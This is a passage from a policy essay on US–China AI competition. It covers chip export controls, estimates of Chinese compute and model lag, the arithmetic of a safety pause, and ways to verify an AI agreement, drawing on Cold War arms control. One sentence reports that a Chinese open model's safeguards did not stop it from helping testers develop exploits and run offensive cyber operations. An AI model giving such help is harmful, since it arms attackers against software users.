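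American politics would limit an agreement even without chip controls. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so he would be unlikely to sign a binding limit on American companies.

Good relations can also delay controls. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have put off restrictions on Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of diverting chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News. If officials tend to wait until relations are already poor before they impose controls, the record will make controls look more harmful to relations than they are.

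### Shallow and deep agreements

Lima and the September summit show that export controls do not block every agreement on AI, even without Bessent's account of Shenzhen. But these agreements did not require either country to give up a model, a chip or a planned data centre. Under the invented payoffs used earlier, a government needed to be only about 9 per cent confident in its rival to exchange warnings, while a China that expected a pause to freeze it in second place needed to be 80 per cent confident to stop racing. If controls lowered Beijing's confidence in Washington from 85 to 40 per cent, it would still exchange warnings but would no longer agree to the pause.

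Washington has never offered China a binding limit on training that would apply equally to both countries, so nobody knows whether Beijing would refuse one because of the chip controls. It is therefore hard to tell from the record so far whether the controls have done no harm or have ruined the chances of a serious agreement. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

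Chinese attitudes to trust may make it especially hard to move from a hotline to agreed limits. Xiao writes that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can build trust gradually, while Chinese diplomats more often treat trust as a condition for cooperating. If so, Washington may expect the hotline to lead to larger agreements, while Beijing sees each new chip rule as a reason not to go further. Xiao thinks real strategic trust on AI is unrealistic but still recommends limited cooperation, including exchanges of information about accidents.

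Washington could reduce some of the damage without selling China more chips. It could give notice of new rules through the AI dialogue, publish the factors it uses to judge licence applications, and promise not to change a particular rule for a fixed period. These steps would not satisfy officials in Beijing who object to the controls themselves, but they would give those officials a way to check whether the United States keeps a promise about AI for more than a few months.

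## Whether export controls deliver the security they promise

Chip controls damage relations with Beijing, and whether that is worth it depends on how much safer they make the United States. People who say the controls work can mean that China has less computing power than it otherwise would, that American companies are further ahead, or that fewer people use AI to build weapons or break into networks. One of these can be true without the others. For example, China could lose half its chips and still stay close behind by copying American models, and a hacker needs only one good model and a rented server to break into networks.

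### How much computing power China could lose

The evidence on computing power is the most direct. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, which wants tighter controls, estimated that rented chips in overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, gives more of the institute's figures in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the chips' performance. The institute put China's current total at about 4.6 million, including a million rented abroad. It expected 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented, with American-designed chips providing about 65 per cent of the total. The estimate came out before Washington restricted remote access in November, so it indicates how much compute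 the new rule could take away.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's current computing power, but a third of what Chinese companies can use to train their most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in bigger clusters. In April, ChinaTalk had estimated that renting supplied more than a third of the total. Smuggling is even harder to measure. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the San Francisco research group Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025. That would be about a third of China's computing power at the time, but the top of Epoch's range is more than five times the bottom.

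Chinese companies expect the November rule to hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training of the company's next models. Listed companies are reluctant to announce such problems, although a chip shortage can also serve as an excuse for a late model. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing power. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, might not release its GLM-5.5 until 2027, but the model was already behind schedule a week after the rule took effect, so the rule probably doesn't explain the whole delay.

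How much China loses depends on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's most useful compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, the six-month delay in the article's title would require stopping somewhat more than half of the rented compute. Much of the visible capacity is in the Malaysian state of Johor, where DayOne runs the two largest sites. DayOne earns 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer with a short-video platform, and ChinaTalk thinks that customer is ByteDance. The rule exempts computing power used only to recommend videos or products, which ByteDance does on a large scale. Chris McGuire, who supports strict controls, warned that a broad reading of this exemption could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through."

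But enforcement can work. 80,000 Hours reports that after Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Some of that trade may have shifted to other routes. American officials can also decline to act on a licence application. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200 chips in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, which would have added roughly as much compute as China's rented supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without a decision.

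### What Huawei can replace

China's leading AI companies still rely on Nvidia chips for their flagship models, especially in the intensive early stages of training, according to Hindustan Times. DeepSeek has reportedly been training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, the main domestic substitute. The report relies on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek did not comment.

If V5 turns out well, it will show that Chinese chips can train a very capable model, but not that China can make enough of them. Huawei planned to produce about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than its customers wanted. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's output this year will be equivalent to between 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the US figure of about 6.9 million. ServerNews cites a higher estimate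 from Epoch, which puts the computing power of Huawei's output at under 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

AI chips need very fast memory, known as high-bandwidth memory. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16 per cent of the AI chips Huawei made this year used Chinese memory, and the rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. The controls on memory and chipmaking machines therefore help keep the controls on finished chips effective. Without them, Huawei could replace Nvidia much sooner.

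The shortage already affects customers. In mid-November DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read, reportedly to free computing power for training. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July. Huawei has moved the launch of its Ascend 960DT training chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

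### How far behind Chinese models are

Fewer chips do not automatically mean worse models, so the American lead needs separate evidence. Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best models overall, using an index that combines many tests of ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap between the two dates was four months, or six when Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with.

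The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

Neither result measures the whole gap between the two countries. Epoch compares open models with closed ones, so it leaves out Chinese companies' closed models and would count an American open model if it were the best available. AISI tested two models on one skill. Both compare released models, while American companies sometimes withhold their most capable ones. Epoch adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving public scores. For both reasons, it thinks the true gap may be longer than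 four months.

Epoch AI compared Chinese and American models directly, using data up to about December 2025, and found that the Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data from 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open models and best models of any kind | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
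| AISI | Two Chinese open models and earlier closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | Leading Chinese and American models | About 6.5 months |

Results also vary between tests of the same skill. The Decoder reports that AISI and the American testing centre jointly examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it well behind the leading American models at attacking software. In one test, which used 41 vulnerabilities in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 could not reach the most difficult stages. A model can seem nearly level with the leaders on general benchmarks but struggle with the tasks that most worry security officials.

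### What the gap would have been without controls

Critics see a small gap between American and Chinese models as proof that the controls have failed. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington kept tightening its controls. Its figure for the current gap is lower than the others cited here, but Epoch's data also show that Chinese models have been much closer since 2024 than they were at first.

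To learn what the controls achieved, one would have to compare China's AI progress with the progress it would have made if it could buy any chip it wanted, which nobody can observe. Comparing China with the United States doesn't answer the question. A six-month gap is a success if the gap would have disappeared without controls, but if it would have been six months anyway, the controls achieved nothing.

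Leaky enforcement makes the small gap even harder to interpret. According to the Institute for Progress, DeepSeek trained the models that alarmed Washington in early 2025 mostly on H800 and H20 chips, which Nvidia had sold to Chinese companies legally. The H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before Washington banned it. The models are often cited as evidence that controls don't work, but they are better evidence of slow rule-making than of what a well-enforced ban would do.

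RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls raise costs without creating an absolute barrier, and that they affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A company can collect enough chips for one impressive model and still lack the chips to serve millions of customers or test many new ideas. Counting impressive models could therefore make the controls look weaker than they are.

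If supporters of the controls blame every disappointing result on loopholes, no result could count against the controls. Supporters could avoid this by saying in advance what they expect from the November rule. If Washington enforces the rule and Chinese companies lose most of their rented chips, but the gap is still six months at the end of 2028, then chip controls probably affect the lead less than their supporters think.

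Other things hold China back as well. Chan, the Brookings researcher, told a House committee that Chinese laboratories are short of capital as well as chips. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that the controls make computing power about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, and says they spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. At American prices, that budget would buy a quarter as much compute. With the higher cost, it buys

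1 / (4 × 1.6) ≈ 16%

On these figures, most of the shortage comes from a lack of money. But the two causes are hard to separate, because a company that turns away subscribers for lack of chips also loses revenue.

Copying makes the effect of controls even harder to see. In an analysis of how poorer laboratories keep up, Epoch AI observes that once one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others know it is possible and work on repeating it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Chip controls can slow this process, but competitors still learn from the breakthroughs they see.

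### From lost chips to a longer lead

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI compute as China. 80,000 Hours reports that this alone should put Chinese models about 13 months behind, but that distillation cuts that lag roughly in half, which is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

These figures fit a simple rule. Sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, so the American advantage amounts to four doublings, and each doubling is worth

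13 / 4 = 3.25 months

Quadrupling China's chips would remove two doublings, or 6.5 months, which is the half that distillation is supposed to close.

Now suppose that the November rule eliminated all 2.8 million of the H100-equivalents that China was expected to rent by the end of 2027, and that Chinese companies found no replacement. China would have 6 million instead of 8.8 million. At the growth rate the institute expected, China would have passed 6 million about eight months earlier, so in terms of compute the rule would have set it back eight months. But the effect on its models would be much smaller:

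log₂(8.8 / 6) × 3.25 ≈ 1.8 months

This is why the six months in ChinaTalk's title are easy to misread. They measure delay in compute, and ChinaTalk cautions that the gap between models is likely to be narrower. The calculation here is crude because it assumes that every doubling is worth the same and that a rented chip is worth no more than any other. Even so, on these figures, completely ending remote access would add about two months to the lead, while completely ending distillation would add more than six. Someone who wants a longer American lead should probably worry at least as much about distillation as about chips, though nobody knows how much distillation American companies can stop.

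### Costs to American companies

Triolo argues that the controls do more harm than good. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), he puts the cost to chip and equipment companies at hundreds of billions of dollars, though he doesn't explain how he arrived at that figure. He says lost sales will leave them less to spend on research for a decade. He also cites his work with the technology entrepreneur Alvin Graylin, in which they concluded that an AI arms race can't be won and already has many losers.

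In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers the controls did not cover. The researchers found no evidence that supply chains moved back to the United States or to friendly countries. The suppliers' share prices fell by more than movements in the wider market could explain, erasing 130 billion dollars of their combined value. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

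That is strong evidence that export controls cost American companies money. But the 130 billion dollars is investors' valuation of the lost business, not an annual loss, and the study covers controls on many technologies besides AI chips. It also came out before the recent shortage of AI chips. 80,000 Hours notes that Amazon expects to be short of computing power this year and next, so if Nvidia cannot sell a chip in China, another customer will buy it. A company that makes chipmaking machines may find it harder to replace a Chinese buyer.

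### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

The critics also argue that controls push China to develop its own chips, so the United States loses sales now and eventually its influence as well. A Chinese company that cannot rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has a good reason to help Huawei fix its software. Tencent's Lau expects Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the longer run, and says the domestic industry is progressing very fast.

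It is less clear that China would have stayed dependent if Washington had kept selling. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200 even after American officials approved them, which suggests it wants its own industry whatever Washington does. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a commission that advises Congress on China, told the Wall Street Journal (in a report republished by Hindustan Times) that Chinese leaders have already decided they cannot depend on democracies for technology. The controls probably speed up a policy Beijing had already chosen, but no one has shown by how much.

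For the next few years, the amount of computing power China can buy matters more than how strongly export controls motivate its chipmakers. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if three million H200s went to China in 2026, Chinese chipmakers could not match that amount of computing power before 2028 or 2029. Sales on that scale might slow Huawei down, but Chinese companies would have the computing power in the meantime. The critics' argument is therefore stronger if the 2030s are the important period, but weak if dangerous AI arrives before 2029, because by then Huawei may only just be catching up with what Washington declined to sell.

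### Dangerous uses

Chip controls are less suited to preventing particular dangerous uses. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. These chips are a negligible part of China's computing power, but they are plenty for a laboratory to run a downloaded model, and a small order is easy to hide inside a larger contract.

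Triolo contends that the companies building China's best models are civilian, and that no Chinese military organisation would send sensitive data to a foreign data centre. He may be right about the data, but a company can train a model abroad and use it at home. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented chips and fly back with it. China's army could later benefit from such a model without sending anything secret abroad.

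Criminals can use a model without owning the chips that trained it. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping testers develop exploits and run offensive cyber operations. Anyone can download the model, including people in countries that no export control covers. Controls could delay the next such model by a few months, giving software companies more time to repair flaws. AISI warns that defenders already have less time than they used to.

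Controls may do more to limit the scale of misuse. One hacker can work with a single server, but a government would need many chips to monitor a whole population with AI or to run thousands of agents attacking foreign networks at once. The November rule's threshold of about 758 H100s is low enough to cover large services as well as training.

### Whether the lead would pay for a pause

Anthropic's Dario Amodei hopes to use the American lead for an extra year or two of safety work. But in a passage Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he accepts that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if democracies slow down by more than their lead. Most measurements of that lead are between four and seven months.

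Slowing down gradually does not get around this limit. Let *L* be the lead in months, *f* the American speed during the slowdown and *c* China's speed, both as fractions of the normal American speed. China catches up after *L* / (*c* − *f*) months. By then, the American companies will have gained

(1 − *f*)*L* / (*c* − *f*) months

of extra time compared with their normal schedule. If China keeps going at the normal American speed, *c* is 1 and the formula reduces to *L*. The extra time is then exactly as long as the lead, whether American companies stop completely or merely slow down. This table uses a lead of 6.5 months.

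| China's speed | Extra time if American companies stop | Extra time if they go at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal American speed | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Three-quarters of it | 8.7 months | 13 months |
| Half of it | 13 months | No limit |

If the United States stopped, China would have to slow to about 54 per cent of the normal American speed for the United States to gain a full year, and to 27 per cent for it to gain two. If the United States slowed to half speed instead, China would have to slow to 77 per cent for a one-year gain and 64 per cent for a two-year gain. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress favour something closer to a partial slowdown. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues suggest that companies should move resources from the riskiest research to safer work if automated AI research became dangerous enough. They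 aren't sure that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the costs, but they too want a longer lead to buy time.

China might well slow down without meaning to, because during a pause there would be less and less American work to copy. But copying would still help Chinese companies catch up to what American companies had already released.

The other possibility is a wider gap, such as the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to see by 2028. By the earlier rule of thumb, completely stopping distillation would raise the lead from 6.5 to 13 months, enough for Amodei's extra year. Reaching 24 months would require adding another 11 months to the lead. That would take about 3.4 doublings of the US compute advantage, to more than ten times its present level. Ending remote access would less than double that advantage.

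This also assumes that Washington would use up its entire lead. A president who insisted on staying three months ahead could use only 3.5 of the 6.5 months for caution. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and no one had a clear answer. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development. With the current lead, a pause of a year or two would require China to hold back as well, and Washington would want a way to verify that it had.

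## Whether verification can take the place of trust

A government that could monitor its rival closely enough would have little need to trust the rival's promises. Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that monitoring technology would let the two countries slow AI development together without having to "naively trust one another". If so, they could start building that technology without settling whether trust or cooperation has to come first.

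### How monitoring changes the trust threshold

In the stag hunt described earlier, a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0, and it has to be 67 per cent sure of its rival. Suppose that Washington monitors Chinese data centres and would catch a secret race three times in four, early enough to resume its own work and get 2 instead of 0. Holding back against a racing rival is then worth, on average,

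(3/4 × 2) + (1/4 × 0) = 1.5

If *p* is the probability that China holds back, restraint is better when

4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) > 2 + *p*

which means when *p* is greater than 1/3. Better monitoring lowers the threshold further.

| Chance of catching a racing rival in time | Trust threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 17% |

No real monitoring is certain to catch a cheat, so some trust is always necessary, but even hostile governments might manage 17 per cent.

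Monitoring also makes cheating less tempting. In the version of the game where racing alone is worth 5, no amount of trust could produce restraint. If the other side would catch a cheat three times in four and start racing too, cheating is worth only

(3/4 × 2) + (1/4 × 5) = 2.75

which is less than the 4 from a joint pause. When both sides monitor each other this well, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt with a threshold of about 29 per cent. Verification can therefore reach people whom Harari's advice could not, because they think the winner of the race will rule the world.

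Rivals who face a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can keep cooperating if each side can detect cheating and expects the other to punish it, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues.

Sceptics doubt that violations would be punished. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, argues in an occasional paper that Washington is usually slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If Washington acted on only half of the violations it caught, the threshold in the first example would rise from 33 to 56 per cent.

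Trust also affects how a government interprets an alarm. Suppose that monitoring catches 75 per cent of violations but raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when the rival is complying. A government that was 80 per cent sure its rival was complying would put the chance of a real violation after an alarm at 65 per cent, and might ask for an explanation. A government that was only 50 per cent sure would put the chance at 88 per cent, and might start racing.

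### What inspectors would have to find out

Imagine an agreement that no company may train a model above a certain size until it has passed agreed safety tests. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, break the inspectors' job into four questions:

- Did the developer train the declared model in the way it claims?
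- Does that model comply with the rules?
- Are known data centres doing any large-scale work that nobody has declared?
- Are there any hidden data centres?

A government that wants to cheat needs only one gap in verification, so a verification scheme is about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors could catch 95 per cent of violations at known sites but only 20 per cent at hidden ones, that government would build a hidden site.

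The RAND paper covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. That would include training a leading model or offering it to millions of people, but not a criminal running a downloaded model on one server.

### Counting chips and data centres

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count. Under a verification system, manufacturers would report every advanced chip they made, and owners would report each chip's location until it was destroyed. Inspectors would then check a random sample of the chips in person.

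The sample can be surprisingly small. Suppose that a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 1 per cent of them, or 10,000, to a hidden site. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

This only works for chips on the register. It would miss smuggled chips, and chips sold before the scheme began would be hard to trace. Inspectors could use satellite images, including infrared ones that show heat, to look for hidden sites, but a determined government could disguise a site or put it underground. Harack and colleagues add that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement would have to count them too or limit what they can do.

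A chip register would give a rival a list of possible targets. Baker and colleagues consider this tolerable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The larger problem is that the register wouldn't show what anyone is doing with the chips.

### Watching power use and network traffic

Suppose a company says that a data centre spent March answering customers' questions. Inspectors could estimate how much electricity and time that work should have taken, then check the power meters they had installed. If the chips used far more power than expected, or the work seemed unnecessarily slow, the company might also have been training a model.

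Network devices could provide more detail by recording a random sample of the data that chips send each other. Chips communicate constantly during training, so inspectors could check whether the traffic fits the work the company declared.

Neither method is precise. If inspectors can measure the computing done in a 100,000-chip data centre only to within 5 per cent, they could miss the work of 5,000 chips. On the earlier assumptions about the speed of an H100, 5,000 of them could perform 10^25 operations in about two months. Inspectors could narrow the margin by monitoring every chip instead of every rack, but that could take millions of devices.

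A power meter reveals little about a model, but a network device reads the data itself. Either could also contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. The RAND paper suggests that the two countries agree on simple public designs, watch the devices being made, take some apart and keep them off the internet. This would shift some of the trust governments need from each other to the devices.

### Chips that record their own work

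Some AI chips can already produce a signed record of what they have done. When such a chip starts up, it checks that it is running only approved basic software. That software logs which program and data the chip used, and the chip signs the record with a secret key so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.

A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run a calculation on data they keep secret from each other. An American inspector could run a secret test on a Chinese company's secret model, and both would see only the result. Nvidia and Huawei have each built or announced versions of this, and the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic.

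In principle this would give inspectors a clearer view than any other method, but the hardware may not be secure enough against a government that wants to cheat. Baker and colleagues cite a report by the chipmaker Intel of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such features on its own chips and those of its competitor AMD. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. At $30,000 each, 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

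Beijing, which is already suspicious of Nvidia's chips, would have to trust hardware designed in America. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

Engineers could go further and make chips that block forbidden work. Such chips would enforce an agreement as well as verify it, but Chinese officials might see them as a remote off switch. The RAND paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

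### Checking training records

A developer could also prove how it trained a model by letting inspectors repeat parts of the training. It would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and code it used, and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint is a short string that reveals nothing about the file's contents but no longer matches if anyone changes them.

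Later, the inspectors would choose a few stretches of the training at random. The developer would bring the files for those stretches to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and inspected. If repeating a stretch there gave nearly the same result as the original, the record would probably be genuine. The same data centre could also be used for safety tests on the finished model.

Both countries would guard the building. In the RAND paper's version, the inspecting side would supply and secure the chips so that nobody could fake the results, and the developer's side would control what left the building so that nobody could steal the model.

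This method addresses the first two questions on the RAND list, about the model's training and its compliance. It can't rule out a second model that the company never mentioned. A clever forgery might also pass simple checks, so researchers are working on checks that are harder to fool. The method also brings a company's most valuable secrets into one building, where a single security failure could expose them.

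### Whistleblowers and interviews

Training a leading model takes many people, and some of them might reveal violations. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially see part of what their employer has declared and meet inspectors regularly in person. Employees could report violations anonymously, perhaps for a reward. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies, while intelligence agencies gathered information separately.

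If each of 300 people had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 95 per cent. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. A government planning to cheat would therefore use a small, carefully chosen group and make sure its members were afraid to talk. As AI does more of the work, such a group could get smaller.

The RAND paper considers these methods the readiest because they need no new technology, but calls their reliability unclear. An engineer who knows about a violation also knows a lot that is unrelated to it, so inspectors would have to keep to a narrow list of agreed questions.

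| Method | What it can establish | How ready it is | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with inspections | How many chips there are, and where | Simple in principle, but hard for older and smuggled chips | Locations and owners |
| Power meters | Whether a known site is doing much undeclared work | Needs more research and many devices | Patterns of use |
| Network devices | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Needs more research, and the best versions need redesigned hardware | Data passing between chips |
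| Chips that record their work | Which code, data and model a chip used | Early versions exist, but their security is doubtful | Little if secure, a great deal if not |
| Checking training records | Whether a declared model was trained as claimed | Needs better tests and a neutral data centre | The model, code and data, if security fails |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations of any kind | Could start soon, but reliability is unclear | Whatever the staff know |

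### How long it would take

Harack and colleagues judged that governments could already verify in 2025 that a shared research project was using its money and chips as agreed. After five years of serious effort, governments could also verify rules on what data centres compute. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be difficult to verify, because the weapons can move and armies don't want rivals examining the software.

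The Oxford and RAND reports agree on most of the methods, but the Oxford report is more optimistic about timing. It says engineers might design, build and deploy monitoring equipment outside the chips in as little as several months, although the difficulty and cost of doing so on a large scale are unknown. New features inside chips would take several years to spread. The RAND report predicts that a cheat could get around both kinds of equipment until much more research is done.

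Even if the verification equipment took only a few years to build, that would be much longer than the American lead of four to seven months, so Washington could not safely stop first and build it during the pause. But the two countries could start developing it now without slowing their AI work or trusting each other. Very little money has gone into it. The RAND paper mentions 4.1 million dollars of grants in 2024 for one promising kind of device, enough to buy about 137 H100 chips at the price the paper gives.

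### Why arms control is rare

Better monitoring equipment may not be enough for verification to replace trust. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why rival states hardly ever agree to build fewer weapons, when doing so could save them a great deal of money. They argue that monitoring thorough enough to show that each state is complying may also reveal enough to help a rival attack. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, there is no deal, even if both would prefer one.

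They find this problem in the Cold War, in the arms competition between the world wars, and in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq shows why a government might fear inspectors. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections there to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

The effect is easy to add to the stag hunt. Suppose that letting inspectors in costs a state *e* points whenever it holds back, whatever its rival does. With monitoring that catches a racing rival three times in four, restraint is better when

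*p* > (0.5 + *e*) / 1.5

If inspection exposes nothing, the trust threshold is 33 per cent. If it reduces the payoff by half a point, the threshold returns to 67 per cent, the same as without monitoring. If the reduction is a full point or more, no level of trust is high enough.

Inspecting AI could seriously harm the security of the country being inspected. An inspector can't carry off a missile, but could take an AI model by copying its weights. A military data centre might also hold intelligence files and war plans, and an inspector who learned how the building was wired or protected could help someone break into it.

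Confidential computing and the neutral data centre are meant to solve this by revealing only the result of a compliance check. *AI Verification* (Harack, April 2026) argued that such tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to reveal their secrets. If they worked, they would considerably weaken Coe and Vaynman's argument, because inspectors could learn more about compliance without learning more about anything else. But a government that discovers only after signing that the system leaks can't get its secrets back.

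Governments can also limit how many secrets verification would expose. Harack and colleagues advise them to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, and to consider checking some activities only after a delay. An army would probably still want to exempt its own data centres, and if the exemption were large, those centres would be an obvious place to hide a forbidden model.

### Satellites and inspectors in the Cold War

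Under the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each used their own satellites to check the other's compliance, without sending inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide anything they were supposed to observe. Missile silos were large and took a long time to build, so each country could count the other's from satellite images, but the images didn't show how many warheads a missile carried. The agreements froze the number of missile launchers but didn't limit warheads, and both countries went on adding them.

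Many of the missiles banned by the 1987 INF Treaty were on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily lose track of. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of missiles and sites. Inspectors then visited the sites, watched the missiles being destroyed and made further visits at short notice. By 1991 the two countries had eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles.

American inspectors also spent years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, which built a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one. Their X-ray machine showed only part of each missile, enough to tell the two types apart without revealing the whole design. The monitoring equipment proposed for AI is an attempt to do the same with software.

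US Secretary of State George Shultz told the Senate in 1988, in testimony that Harack and colleagues quote, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." He thought the treaty's combination of checks was good enough.

### Whether trust came before inspection

SALT I needed little trust because satellites could monitor compliance without the other side's cooperation. Signing it did not require much goodwill either. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that the Nixon administration sought American advantage as well as stability and disarmament when it negotiated SALT I's limits on missile defences.

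The INF Treaty is better evidence for people who want trust to come before verification. Soviet leaders had long rejected inspections on their territory as a form of spying, and the politics had to change before inspectors could go in. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and in 1986 the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspections of its military exercises. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, an article from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that political change usually comes first, because two governments must be open to a deal before anyone can work out how to enforce it.

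But a new leader can make a deal possible without inspiring trust. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty after a change of leadership or social unrest can itself create an opportunity for arms control, according to New Books Network's summary, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

Working together on verification can also help. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with advancing arms control. The Cold War therefore suggests that intrusive inspection needs some willingness at the start, though not necessarily general trust between the two governments, and that trust can grow from there.

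Inspection also doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last. The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019, a delay that would be far too long for AI. In February 2023 Russia suspended its part in the inspections and data exchanges under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

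### How AI differs from missiles

Unlike a missile silo, which has one purpose, a data centre can serve customers and train a model on the same day. AI has the two features that together make arms control hardest, according to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023): its military and civilian uses look alike, and it is deeply integrated into armies and the economy.

Katzke and Futerman think verification could work for superintelligence, because a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. They say verification has worked before under these conditions. That might be true of a secret government programme, but it is less convincing if superintelligence comes from a company like OpenAI or Alibaba, which would train it on much the same chips it uses for everything else.

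A limit on AI would also need regular revision, unlike one on missiles, because better software gets more capability from the same chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely. They think verification would be more useful for monitoring the most advanced systems, so that governments could prepare defences before others developed similar ones.

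How much verification a country demands depends on what it would lose if the other side cheated. Governments agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after spending decades working out how to check compliance. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. A government that expects AI to be decisive in war will want inspections at least as strict as those for chemical weapons, while one that expects only commercial gains may settle for less.

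### When information makes a race more dangerous

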